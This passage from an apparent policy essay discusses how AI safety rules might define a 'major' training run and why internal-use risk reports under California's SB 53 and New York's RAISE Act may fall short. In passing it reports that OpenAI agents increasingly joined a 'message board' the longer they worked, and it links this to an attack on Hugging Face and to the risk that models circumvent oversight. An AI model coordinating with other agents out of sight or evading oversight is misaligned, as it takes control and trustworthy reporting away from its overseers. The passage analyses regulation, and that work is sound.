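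The rule would also have to define a "major" run. A definition based on computing power would be easy to check, but a company can change a model's behaviour considerably in a smaller run that starts from an existing model. OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent, among other things, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. The rule could therefore also class a run as major if it gives a model new abilities or more autonomy, although this would lead to arguments about which changes qualify.

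Another objection is that a required document may not improve safety if its author decides what is good enough. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models used only inside a company receive little outside scrutiny. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A requirement for safety cases could have the same weakness unless a regulator or independent reviewer had the power to reject one.

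Under these laws, developers report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. OpenAI first observed the message board internally only 54 days before the alert that uncovered the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two quarterly reports. SB 53 separately gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, but these deadlines are useful only once a company knows it has had an incident.
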